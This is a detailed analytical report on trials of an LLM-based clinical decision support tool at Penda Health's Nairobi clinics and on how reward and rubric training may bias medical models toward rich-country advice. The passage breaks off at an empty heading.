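The reviewers judged that 99% of the model's responses agreed with local guidelines, but that 3.4% contained invented or clinically inaccurate content. In one visit, a clinician's only diagnosis for a 25-year-old woman was a runny nose. The model identified signs of anemia in her blood count, and the clinician added anemia to her record.

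Reviewers also found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 responses (7.8%) and rated 37 of these as major safety concerns. The most common problem was an unsuitable drug, in 54 responses. The 7.8% figure is compatible with the 99% figure because a response can follow the guidelines overall and still contain one bad recommendation. Clinicians fully or partly adopted the advice in 67 cases, but a check of later records found no resulting patient injuries.

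Penda's own staff had earlier rated 100 cases and found no unsafe advice. If 7.8% of responses were really harmful, the chance of finding none in 100 cases would be about 1 in 3,000. The outside doctors must have applied a stricter standard, unless the advice had become much worse.

Clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful recommendations but only 22% of the beneficial ones. Part of the difference may come from how much effort each required. When the researchers reviewed the major safety concerns again, they found that most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already chosen. Following that advice meant keeping the existing plan, whereas following good advice usually meant changing it. Many of the major concerns were also matters of judgment, and a single reviewer contributed 10 of the 37.

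### Advice that did not suit the setting

Reviewers marked advice as unsuitable for the patient's culture, circumstances or resources in only 7 of the 1,469 responses. They judged that the model had fully adapted its advice in 309 responses, and in the other 1,153 they saw no constraint in the notes that called for adapting it. On a separate question about diagnosis, they found that 78 responses only partly fit the patient's clinical and social context and 7 didn't fit it at all.

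The model mistakenly flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although slightly lower readings are expected in Nairobi because it is about 1,800 meters above sea level. It also misinterpreted "FGC," a local abbreviation for "fair general condition," as female genital circumcision.

Agweyu and colleagues write that inappropriate advice was often poorly tailored to Kenyan primary care, recommending tests that the clinics didn't have or drugs missing from local lists. The count of 7 seems too low for "often," but reviewers may have recorded an unavailable drug simply as an unsuitable one. Like the graders of the written cases, they couldn't check a clinic's stock.

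Even a few such mistakes can make clinicians ignore the rest of the advice. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) studied the use of version 1 and gathered the views of 42 Penda staff. According to the safety study, clinicians told the team that they lost confidence in the tool when it suggested a drug that was unavailable or outside the local protocol.

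### How Penda fitted version 2 to its clinics

Version 1 had no Kenyan guidelines in its prompt and no special training on Kenyan cases. For version 2, Penda kept GPT-4o and wrote much more detailed instructions, which describe a Nairobi clinic staffed by clinical officers. Penda also instructed the model not to fault a clinician for leaving out a test that only a larger hospital can do, and to consider local diseases without focusing too heavily on tropical ones.

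Some instructions correct very specific mistakes. The prompt lists nitrofurantoin and cephalosporins as the first choices for a urinary infection in Kenya. It also states that Zefcolin is a cough syrup, because even a model with extensive medical knowledge could mistake it for a cephalosporin antibiotic from its name.

Penda also changed when the advice appears. The tool now checks the record automatically whenever the clinician finishes a section, such as the patient's history, tests, diagnosis or treatment. A green mark means no concern, and a yellow bell marks advice the clinician can ignore. A red alert opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge, but the clinician still makes the decision.

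Penda had first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and felt awkward taking it back. During the first month of use, staff found that the system had become too slow, so engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Penda also adjusted the prompt after clinicians complained about requests for tests they couldn't do.

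The clinics in these studies are fairly well equipped. Each has a pharmacy and can do blood counts, malaria tests, HIV tests and ultrasound, but they have no CT or MRI scanners and no otoscopes for examining ears. The tool could therefore adapt to a modest city clinic, but the studies didn't test it where the nearest laboratory is hours away.

### Fewer errors in the records

In the quality study, Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access to version 2. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated records without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The panel received a list of the available tests and drugs, so they could avoid penalizing clinicians for not having a scanner.

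| Type of error | Reduction with the tool | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% | 21.9% to 40.5% |
| Tests | 10.3% | 1.0% to 18.8% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 6.9% to 24.2% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 6.8% to 18.3% |

These are relative reductions. The published figures imply that the physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. That is a worthwhile improvement, equal to one fewer visit with an error for every 14 patients, but about half the visits with the tool still had one.

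The physicians were judging records, so some of the improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care. The tool prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without. A clinician might examine a child's neck with or without the tool, for example, but record the examination only when the tool prompts for it. Fuller notes probably explain part of the large effect on history and examination. They explain less of the effect on treatment, since physicians also found unsuitable drugs in fewer visits, 52.3% with the tool compared with 59.4% without.

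The ratings were also rather noisy, as two physicians judging the same record agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than expected by chance (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, but the physicians rated the records blind and Penda randomly assigned the clinicians.

In the later trial, independent Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and again rated the records more highly when clinicians had the tool. The odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. But the trial found no clear difference in more specific measures of care: correct antibiotic use, incorrect malaria prescriptions, treatment of high blood pressure and referral of malnourished children. Some of these measures covered few patients. For incorrect malaria prescriptions, the odds ratio was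 0.76 with an interval from 0.17 to 3.43, so the tool could have made them much less common or much more common.

### Effects on patients' health

Neither study that compared groups found a clear effect on patients' health. In the quality study, Penda phoned patients about eight days after their visit, and only about 39% answered. Of those seen by clinicians with the tool, 3.8% were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

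Patients' own accounts are also an imperfect check on their care. Patients who had received an unsuitable drug were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9% compared with 12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that these patients felt they had got the medicine they needed.

The randomized trial's main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or having a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Researchers telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians who didn't know which group a patient was in judged each reported event.

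Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). This result is compatible with a large benefit, no effect or slight harm.

It may seem suspicious that the adjustment reversed the direction of the result. But the two groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, Kawangware, the trial included 329 patients with the tool and only 24 without, while at Pipeline it included 90 with the tool and 585 without. An invented example shows how this can mislead:

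| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic where failure is rare | 40 of 4,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Clinic where failure is common | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 128 of 4,000 (3.2%) |
| Both clinics | 80 of 5,000 (1.6%) | 136 of 5,000 (2.7%) |

The tool did better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients were at the clinic where failure was common. Adjusting for the clinic is therefore reasonable, but a benefit that appears only after adjustment, and isn't statistically significant even then, is weak evidence that the tool helped.

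The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favored the tool. This is weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate toward the average for all the clinics.

### Why the trial could have missed a benefit

The researchers planned the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. That would be a remarkable result for a tool that comments on notes. A smaller effect needs many more patients. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference, the number of patients in each group is roughly

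n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, n is about 10,800. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, and the trial's planners allowed for this by multiplying by 1.5. Detecting the smaller fall would therefore take more than 32,000 patients in total, over three times as many as the trial enrolled.

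Even a tool that prevents many errors may reduce treatment failure only slightly. Most patients at these clinics recover within two weeks, including many whose treatment contained an error. If errors cause half of the 20 failures per 1,000 patients, and the tool prevents 13% of those errors, it would prevent 1.3 failures per 1,000, far too few for this trial to detect.

The trial's best estimate was larger, at 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest, which is fair for one patient. But across Penda's 400,000 or so visits a year, 5 fewer per 1,000 would be 2,000 fewer failures. Some benefits could also appear after the 14 days, for example from treating anemia or avoiding unnecessary antibiotics.

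The model cost about 4 cents per patient, not counting the cost of building the tool, maintaining it and supporting the staff who use it. Spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient with the tool, but the researchers looked for this saving only after the trial.

### Harms in the two later studies

The trial recorded 27 hospitalizations and 6 deaths, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. In the main analysis, 14 patients in the group with the tool and 17 in the group without it died or were hospitalized. These numbers are too small to rule out a rare harm.

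Physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts. They judged 918 to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral and 42 (4.2%) unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. That rate isn't directly comparable with the 7.8% in the safety study, because reviewers there judged long replies, not short warnings.

A bigger problem was that clinicians often didn't act on the good alerts. They fully followed only 195 of the 1,000, partly followed 573 and ignored 232. The physicians thought the clinician's response was justified in just 284 cases.

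Ignoring or missing a warning can have serious consequences. During the first month of the quality study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died. The tool had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but the clinician may never have seen them because red alerts were not reliably visible at that stage. In the comparison group, where the tool ran in the background without showing clinicians its output, a young adult with chest pain died after the tool had flagged the need for a closer examination. The study's review found no case in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm.

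### The model, the local instructions and the coaching

None of the studies can show how much of the benefit came from GPT-4o and how much from supporting clinicians in using it. The best evidence on that support comes from comparing two periods of the quality study. In the first month, clinicians had the tool and some initial training. Penda then added coaching, asked respected colleagues at each clinic to promote the tool, and told clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they ranked against their peers.

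The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4.3% in the first month to 12.7% afterwards, and the reduction in diagnostic errors grew from 6.4% to 16.0%. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to about 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% among those without it. Coaching seems very likely to have made clinicians pay more attention to the alerts.

The evidence that coaching reduced errors is weaker. The confidence intervals for the two periods overlap, and the difference could be due to chance. The effect on errors in testing was slightly larger before the coaching. Penda also made the tool faster and improved its prompt during the first month, so coaching wasn't the only change.

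Unresolved alerts are also an imperfect measure of clinicians' performance, because a clinician can sometimes clear an alert by adding a sentence to the notes without treating the patient differently. The measured effect on treatment errors was larger when language models rated the records instead of physicians (21.5% with GPT-4.1). Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because clinicians had revised those records in response to another language model.

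The researchers added no incentives to use the tool during the trial. The results are therefore a better guide to what would happen if another clinic simply switched the tool on, although Penda's clinicians had already had months of training and coaching.

The effect of the local instructions is even less certain, because no group of clinicians used version 2 with a generic prompt. Even with the long prompt, clinicians in the quality study asked for closer agreement with Kenyan guidelines. One mentioned meningitis, heart attacks and dangerously high blood pressure as problem areas, and another wanted the tool to include locally available drugs.

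Penda could measure the effect of localization fairly easily by using the tool's "shadow mode," which checks records without showing clinicians the result. It could run a generic prompt and the Kenyan prompt on the same visits, then ask local physicians to judge both sets of alerts without knowing which prompt produced them. This would show whether the Kenyan prompt improves the advice, but not whether better advice would change treatment.

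The model may also have had less room to improve care at Penda than it would elsewhere. Several years earlier, Penda had introduced simple automatic reminders for common conditions, along with other improvements. Within a year, the share of care that followed guidelines rose from the national level of about 40% to over 90%. A clinic without such a system might gain more from AI Consult, or it might get much of the same benefit from simple reminders.

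### What the written cases did not predict

Models far outscored Kenyan doctors on the written cases that Mwaniki and colleagues used, but those scores didn't show how clinicians would respond to a model's advice. In the safety study, the advice clinicians requested led to no change in their notes in 62% of visits. In 362 visits, the clinician continued with a potentially harmful plan after the model gave helpful guidance.

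In the clinic, unlike in a written case, the model has only the information a busy clinician has typed. In three of the 12 safety reports reviewed in the quality study, the tool couldn't have helped because the clinician hadn't recorded the necessary detail or the patient had left before care was complete.

Written cases also leave out timing. Some clinicians at Penda were used to completing the record after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, when any advice would have come too late, so Penda had to coach them to write their notes during the visit. The tool can also take time that a clinic may not have. In the quality study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, although in the trial the median was 11 minutes in both groups.

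All three studies took place in private clinics in a city, and the trial excluded patients who needed emergency treatment or immediate referral. They therefore provide little evidence about a patient like the feverish girl in the Ugandan village, for whom the hardest decision is whether to travel.

*Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* provides some early evidence from rural Kenya, where four facilities used a tool called AIFYA for 550 newborns. Its designers based it on the national newborn guidelines and made it work without a constant internet connection. Experts rated 75% of its recommendations as correct, 15% as partly correct, and the other 10% as neither. Yet 92% of users agreed that the tool was useful, so staff approval is a poor substitute for checking the advice. A fuller test would also record newborn survival.

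## How training rewards can favor rich-country answers

Penda's long prompt adapted GPT-4o's advice to Nairobi after OpenAI had finished training the model. The training itself may cause some of the problems that a prompt like this has to correct. A reward can push a model toward advice for rich countries even when the people scoring its answers are competent and fair, because they often have to guess where the patient is.

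### Averaging over imagined settings

Suppose a mother writes that her son has fallen, hit his head and keeps vomiting, and she doesn't mention where they live. The model could recommend a brain scan now (answer A). It could recommend keeping him under observation at the nearest clinic, with a list of danger signs that call for a transfer (answer B). Or it could recommend the scan if a scanner is within reach and observation if not (answer C). Each rater scores the answers for the setting they have in mind. These scores are invented:

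| Answer | Rich setting | Poor setting |
|---|---|---|
| A: scan now | +10 | −5 |
| B: observe at the clinic | +4 | +9 |
| C: scan if possible, otherwise observe | +8 | +8 |

Answer A does harm in the poor setting because the family may spend a day and their savings looking for a scanner. The reward model sees the mother's message and the answer, but not the setting that the rater imagined. If a share w of the ratings assume a rich setting, a reward model that learns to predict the scores will settle on the average:

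reward = w × score in a rich setting + (1 − w) × score in a poor setting

This gives 15w − 5 for A and 9 − 5w for B, so A beats B when w, the share of raters who picture a hospital with a scanner, is above 0.7. This can happen even if no rater cares less about poor patients.

Answer C scores 8 whatever the rich share w is, so it beats A and B when w is between 20% and 87%. But C is longer because it contains two plans. If the reward subtracts 2 points for the extra length, C drops to 6. When w is 80%, A averages 7 and B averages 5, so the length penalty makes A the winner instead of C.

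Averaging is sometimes reasonable. If 80% of the people who send this message really do live near a scanner, A does more good on average than B. But averaging can favor the wrong answer when the raters' assumptions don't match the users' circumstances. If half of the users live in poor settings, A averages only 2.5 points across all users, compared with 6.5 for B and 8 for C before the penalty.

The calculation also assumes that the message contains no clue to the setting. If the mother mentions a village in Uganda and the raters take it into account, the reward can favor A in some conversations and B in others. If the raters overlook the village, the model learns to ignore a stated location.

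### When raters compare answers

Developers often ask raters to pick the better of two answers instead of scoring each one. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that a reward model trained in the standard way on such comparisons ranks answers by how often they win on average. This voting rule is called the Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs.

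This makes the result in the example worse. Raters who imagine a rich setting prefer A to C and C to B, and raters who imagine a poor one have the reverse order. If w is the share of raters who imagine a rich setting, A wins a share w of its comparisons, B wins 1 − w, and C always wins half. A therefore ranks first whenever more than 50% of raters imagine a rich setting, and C never ranks first, even without a length penalty. At 60% rich, A ranks first despite having the lowest average score (4, compared with 6 for B and 8 for C).

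This happens because a comparison doesn't record how much better one answer is. Choosing A over C gains 2 points in the rich setting and loses 13 in the poor one, but the comparison from each setting counts as one vote. Collecting more votes doesn't solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the average scores from comparisons alone.

However, the outcome depends on which answers the raters see. Suppose they also compare a useless but harmless answer worth −2 in both settings. This answer beats A in the poor setting and always loses to C, so C now wins two-thirds of its comparisons and comes first when the rich share is between 50% and 67%. Real raters may also prefer C because they notice that they don't know where the child is.

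Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example in which a chatbot helps students apply to college and most of its users have high incomes. These users prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This helps the majority slightly but hurts the students who need the grant.

One way to detect the problem is to have the reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on data that mixed helpfulness and harmlessness ratings without labeling which was which. The answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness ratings and 77% for the harmlessness ratings, but only 53% for the mixture. A similar check could flag answer A as one whose value depends on something missing from the data. It would fail if every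 rater pictured a city hospital, because they would all agree.

### Where the weights come from

A rubric often reflects one author's assumption about where the patient is, so the score for a single conversation may not average over different settings. The averaging happens across thousands of training conversations, as the model learns whichever default earns the most points overall. How much rich settings count in that average depends on who supplies the conversations, who writes the rubrics and which model grades the answers.

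*Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) trained models on 4,000 of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations and tested them on the other 1,000. Any bias toward rich countries in HealthBench would therefore affect both the training and the test.

In one question from HealthBench Hard, an obstetrics resident asks whether to raise a pregnant patient's insulin dose and cites the guideline of the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists. *Baichuan-M2* (2025), which describes a Chinese medical model, presents the model's answer as a good one, partly because it involves diabetes educators in the patient's diet. That is sensible advice for someone following American guidelines, but a model that often earns points for it in training may also recommend diabetes educators to a clinic with one nurse.

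Training conversations can also steer a model away from rich-country answers. Baichuan's developers trained their model partly on dialogues with simulated patients, some of whom were short of money and resisted expensive treatment. These dialogues bring cost into the training, but not necessarily a lack of nearby care, since a patient who objects to a price may still live near a good hospital.

When a language model writes new rubrics based on existing ones, it can copy the assumptions in them. *InfiMed-ORBIT* gave a model relevant HealthBench rubrics as examples and had it write new ones, producing 25,020 criteria for 2,082 conversations. If a HealthBench physician assumed a scanner was available, the new rubrics may contain the same assumption, which would be as wrong for a village without one as the Brazilian emergency number was for Japan.

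Baichuan's developers also trained a model to write rubrics, using examples that clinical experts had selected and weighted. On 100 test cases, its rubrics were 92.7% consistent with the experts' choices. But two criteria counted as consistent if they covered the same dimension, such as treatment. A criterion requiring a scan could therefore match one requiring observation, so the figure is weak evidence that the rubrics suit a particular clinic.

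The grader's assumptions matter most when a criterion is general, because the grader then has to supply the local facts. *Health-SCORE* found that training on general, reusable criteria worked about as well as training on rubrics that people wrote for each case, and cost much less, so developers have good reason to use general criteria.

In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen3-32B graded its own answers during training, using HealthBench rubrics, and then got a higher overall score than OpenAI's o3 on HealthBench Hard. But if Qwen writes answers suited to a well-equipped hospital, it will probably grade them by that standard too.

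Length penalties are the last way training rewards can favor rich-country answers, and Baichuan's system shows how large they can be. During rubric training, the model's answers tended to "cover everything," so the developers added a bonus of 4 divided by the square root of the answer's length in tokens. The bonus applies only when a group of answers scores well, and the group's weakest answers don't get it.

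With rubric scores running from 0 to 1, a 300-token answer gets a bonus of 0.23 and a 600-token answer gets 0.16. If 10 points in the head-injury example correspond to 1 on this scale, doubling the length lowers C's score by about 0.7 points instead of 2. When the rich share is 80%, C then scores 7.3 and still beats A. A mild length penalty can therefore shorten answers without removing the conditional ones, but a harsher penalty may remove them.

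### What medical models learned from rubrics

The clearest results by theme come from *InfiMed-ORBIT*, which trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on larger and larger sets of conversations. The scores below are from HealthBench Hard, graded by GPT-4.1.

| Training conversations | Global health | Emergency referrals | Context seeking | Health data tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 0 | 7.0 |
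| About 2,000 | 30.2 | 39.9 | 37.8 | 6.2 | 27.5 |
| About 8,000 | 34.6 | 44.6 | 49.1 | 9.3 | 33.6 |
| About 28,000 | 41.9 | 51.6 | 50.5 | 10.8 | 37.3 |

The global health score rose by 34.8 points, slightly more than the total score. This is some evidence against a simple version of the worry that rubric rewards improve medical answers generally but leave poorer countries behind.

This evidence is weak, though, because the examples for the training rubrics came from the rest of HealthBench. *InfiMed-ORBIT* excluded the HealthBench Hard conversations from training, but the same group of physicians wrote both sets of rubrics. If they shared an assumption about what resources clinics have, the model could learn it and earn points for it on the test.

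The model also improved far more in completeness (from 0.8 to 48.9) than in accuracy (from 24.1 to 38.1). The global health theme gives credit for both general and local advice, so much of the gain may come from fuller answers that would suit any country.

Baichuan-M2 scored 57.1 on the global health questions in the full HealthBench, the highest of the models its developers compared. GPT-4.1 had scored 39.8 in OpenAI's original results. It is unclear how much the reward contributed, because Baichuan's developers also gave the model extra medical text and trained it on 2 million example answers before the rubric stage. Other projects focus on the overall HealthBench score. *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (2025), for example, uses it as its main measure.

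No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to train a medical model on rubrics and then compare its advice for patients in rich and poor countries. The global health scores are the closest substitute, but they can't show whether training made answer A more likely for a family without a scanner.

### LocQA and the American default

Better evidence that later training can change a model's default comes from outside medicine. *Location Not Found*, by Google researchers and others, introduces LocQA, a test of 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the emergency phone number, the legal drinking age and the start of the fiscal year. It covers 12 languages and 49 locales, each a country paired with a language, with 2,156 answers in total. The questions don't name a country, so the only clue to it is the language.

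The researchers measured US bias in 32 models as

US bias = share of replies that contain the US answer − share expected by coincidence

The second term is needed because some countries share the American answer. Indonesia's listed drinking age, for example, is also 21. In the 11 languages other than English, the US answer appeared in 50% of replies, compared with an expected 26%. The difference ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 percentage points for xAI's Grok 4.

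In 17.5% of all replies, the model gave a correct local answer and added the American one. For example, when asked in Korean for an international phone code, one model listed the codes for Korea, the United States and Japan. The American answer completely replaced the local one in only 6.5% of replies. In another 8.7%, countries sharing the language had different answers, and the model chose the one that matched the US.

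The researchers then compared about a dozen open models before and after instruction tuning. They began each prompt with three neutral examples, such as 2 + 2 = 4, so the untuned base models would answer in the right format. In their chart of the scores, the tuned version had more US bias than the base version in every model family.

Tuned models also listed more answers per question, and the increase in US bias correlated closely with the increase in the number of answers (r = 0.95). This makes the result less alarming for medicine, because LocQA would count answer C as biased toward the US if one of its branches gave American advice, even if the other gave the advice a Ugandan nurse needed. Because the comparison uses total US bias, it can't show whether tuning made models replace the local answer more often. Tuning also helped by generally making answers more even across countries that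 share a language.

Some of the gap between base and tuned models could also come from how the test counts answers. Tuned models that more often gave an answer the grader could recognize tended to have higher US bias (r = 0.80). If the base models gave fewer recognizable answers, they would look less biased for that reason alone.

The researchers also named the locale in the prompt. More accurate models tended to give the US answer in a larger share of their errors, which the researchers interpret as a bias that persists as models improve. But a more accurate model can still give fewer wrong US answers in total, because it makes fewer errors. For example, a weak model with 40 errors, 20% of them US answers, would give eight wrong US answers, while a strong model with 10 errors, 40% of them US answers, would give four.

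LocQA has no questions about treatment. Its question closest to health care is about the emergency number, which belongs to the category with the most US bias. In that category, the American answer appeared in 40.6% of replies, compared with an expected 10.3%. For questions about law, it appeared in 58.9%, compared with an expected 53.8%. US bias in medical advice could resemble that in either category. LocQA's only African locales are South Africa, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and its measure of US bias excludes questions in English, the language a nurse in Uganda might well use.

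### Rewards, imitation or pretraining

Instruction tuning usually includes training on example answers as well as training with a reward, and either could change a model's default answer. Even a perfect measure of the change after tuning therefore wouldn't show how much of it the reward caused. Separating the two effects requires a model whose developers release a copy after each stage.

In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) asked the OLMo models 1,320 questions in English about topics such as food, politics and health, and told them to choose a place. They measured how evenly the answers were spread over countries using a normalized entropy, which is 1 for a perfectly even spread and 0 if every answer names the same country.

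| Model | After pretraining | After imitation | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

The spread narrowed mostly during imitation, when the models began to favor the United States and Japan. It changed much less in the later stage, where any rewards would be used, and widened slightly in three of the four models. The reward therefore doesn't seem to be the main cause of the narrowing, at least in these models.

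Choosing a country for a question about food is quite different from assuming one for a patient, and few people would expect a medical chatbot to default to Japan. The base models also got a differently worded prompt. Training a model to imitate another model's answers can also pass on the effects of the other model's reward training. Baichuan's developers used DeepSeek R1 to write much of the reasoning in their example answers. If reward training had given R1 a preference for certain answers, Baichuan-M2 could have learned it from those examples before its own rubric training began.

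Pretraining is another plausible explanation for this bias. In LocQA, larger models had more US bias both before and after instruction tuning, so tuning can't be the whole cause. The brain and spine scan study also suggests that models often lack knowledge of other countries' guidelines, a gap that no reward would create. *DiSCo* (2026) found that when six models chose among options from 12 cultures without context, they picked the UK or US option about 35% of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance. It attributes this to unbalanced training data, but all six models had already been instruction-tuned, so the result fits either explanation.

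The effect of later training probably depends on its data. *Whose Norms?* (2026) tested how models weigh cultural norms against a person's own preferences. Instruction tuning moved Llama and Qwen models toward personal preferences but moved DeepSeek and Mistral models toward cultural norms. This is a reason not to expect every developer's training to push models in the same direction, though the test didn't measure American bias.

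Pretraining can also affect the reward, because a reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found consistent differences in values between reward models built on Meta's Llama and those built on Google's Gemma. The differences remained when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and amount of preference data. Using a balanced group of raters may therefore not be enough to produce a balanced reward.

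A reward can also only reinforce answers that the model already produces, so a rubric that gives 9 points for recommending observation of the child at a clinic has no effect if the model's answers never include that recommendation.

Gaps in knowledge from pretraining are the best-supported explanation for why models get national guidelines wrong. Imitation may also narrow the range of places they assume. The argument that averaging rewards can favor rich-country advice is sound, but nobody seems to have shown that it causes this preference in a medical model.

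Researchers could test this fairly directly by taking several copies of one model that had finished its imitation stage and giving them reward training on the same conversations, with no location stated. Physicians would write two rubrics for each conversation, one for a city hospital and one for a rural clinic. The copies would differ only in the share of conversations graded with the city rubric, say 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 100%. One more copy would get no reward training.

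The researchers would then ask every copy new questions that give no location, along with direct questions about what a rural clinic should do. If the reward determines which setting the model assumes by default, the advice should shift toward scanners as the share of city rubrics rises, even among copies that answer the direct questions equally well. If pretraining or imitation determines it, all the copies should give similar advice. Repeating the training with a length penalty would show whether the penalty eliminates conditional answers. *InfiMed-ORBIT* trained its 4-billion-parameter model on eight graphics processors, so the main expense would probably be the physicians' time.

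## Tying rewards to local guidelines and local practice

A rubric needs a standard for good advice in a particular place. If that standard is one physician's opinion, the reward depends on where the physician imagines the patient to be. Developers could instead use the country's published guidelines, or have the model learn from what local doctors prescribe. These two standards can differ, because guidelines describe what doctors should do, while prescriptions also depend on which drugs the local pharmacy has in stock.

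### Qhala's proposal

Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), from the Kenyan organization Qhala, argue for guidelines in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*. They say HealthBench relies on expert opinion when it should rely on strong clinical evidence. One doctor's habits or one region's customs can then become part of the grading criteria, and an automated grader may add more biases. They consider this problem worse in low- and middle-income countries, where mismatches with regional guidelines are common. They also object that HealthBench has few cases on neglected tropical diseases, which mainly affect poor communities and include sleeping sickness and snakebite.

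The first step in the roadmap is to link each criterion to a guideline and record the edition. For the dog-bite patient in India, a criterion that rewards recommending immunoglobulin could cite the 2015 national rabies guidelines. When a new edition appears, the developers can find every criterion that depends on the old one.

The next step gives more weight to criteria with better evidence. Many guideline panels use a system called GRADE, which rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. One simple way to use the ratings would be

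score = sum of (points × evidence weight) for criteria met / sum of (points × evidence weight) for all positive criteria

Finally, the patient's context can override a rule. If the clinic has no immunoglobulin, a criterion for sending the patient to a hospital that stocks it could apply instead of the one for giving it at the clinic. Mutisya and colleagues would also feed patients' later outcomes back into the reward.

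The paper doesn't test the proposal. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) classifies it as a critique for which no models were run.

Weighting criteria by strength of evidence could work against the poorest clinics. If a family can't take a child with severe malaria to hospital, WHO advises continuing the suppositories, but this advice is based on expert opinion. Suppose it and some less urgent general advice backed by strong evidence are each worth 8 points. With a weight of 0.25 for expert opinion and 1 for strong evidence, the malaria advice drops to 2 points while the general advice stays at 8, even though the suppositories may be the only treatment the child can get. Weighting each criterion by how strongly the guideline panel recommends it would be better, because under GRADE a panel can make a strong recommendation on weak evidence when a life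 is at stake.

Linking criteria to guidelines also doesn't add cases that the training set lacks. If no training conversation involves sleeping sickness, guidelines on it have no effect on the reward. Developers would have to write new cases from the guidelines, as Bergamaschi and colleagues did with *BMJ Best Practice*.

### How many criteria already match a guideline

HealthBench Professional, the newer version of HealthBench for clinicians, agrees fairly well with guidelines. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to look for a passage supporting each of its 1,135 criteria, then inspected results by hand. They set aside 150 criteria as not clinical. Guidelines or similar documents supported 881 of the remaining 985 (89%) and contradicted 28. For 67 criteria the document had nothing relevant, and for 9 it noted a gap in the evidence. Allowing for errors, they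 estimated that 86% were supported.

This weakens the worry that rubrics mostly contain doctors' personal opinions, but not the worry about regional bias. A criterion that rewards a statin for the 46-year-old woman with diabetes would count as supported because US guidelines recommend it, even though UK guidance doesn't. Kaul and Khurshid don't break their results down by country, but they published the result for each criterion, so someone could count how many rest on American documents. The share is probably large, since nearly all the tasks with an identifiable country in InclusionMed's five tests were set in the United States.

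Some of the 150 excluded criteria are about seeking context. A guideline can specify the treatment for rabies, but it usually doesn't cover when a chatbot should ask where the dog was. Under Qhala's proposal, part of the rubric would therefore still depend on expert judgment.

Kaul and Khurshid don't think matching guidelines is good enough. In large studies, doctors followed guidelines in only about 55–60% of their care, so physicians who write criteria may be deferring to documents instead of drawing on their experience. They describe an 87-year-old woman who wasn't taking her pills reliably. One of her heart drugs was making her legs swell, and she was taking a second drug for the swelling. Her physician stopped the first and reduced the second. OpenEvidence, a medical AI service, followed the heart-failure guidelines and recommended more of the second drug. Guidelines seldom cover patients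 who can't follow the standard plan, which includes every patient at a clinic without the recommended drug.

Kaul and Khurshid would rather train and test models on real patients' outcomes. Of the 4,609 published evaluations they considered, only 16 were reusable tests of treatment that used such outcomes. It is also hard to judge one model's advice by outcomes. Penda's trial had nearly 10,000 patients, which was too few to show whether the tool helped.

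### Whose guidelines

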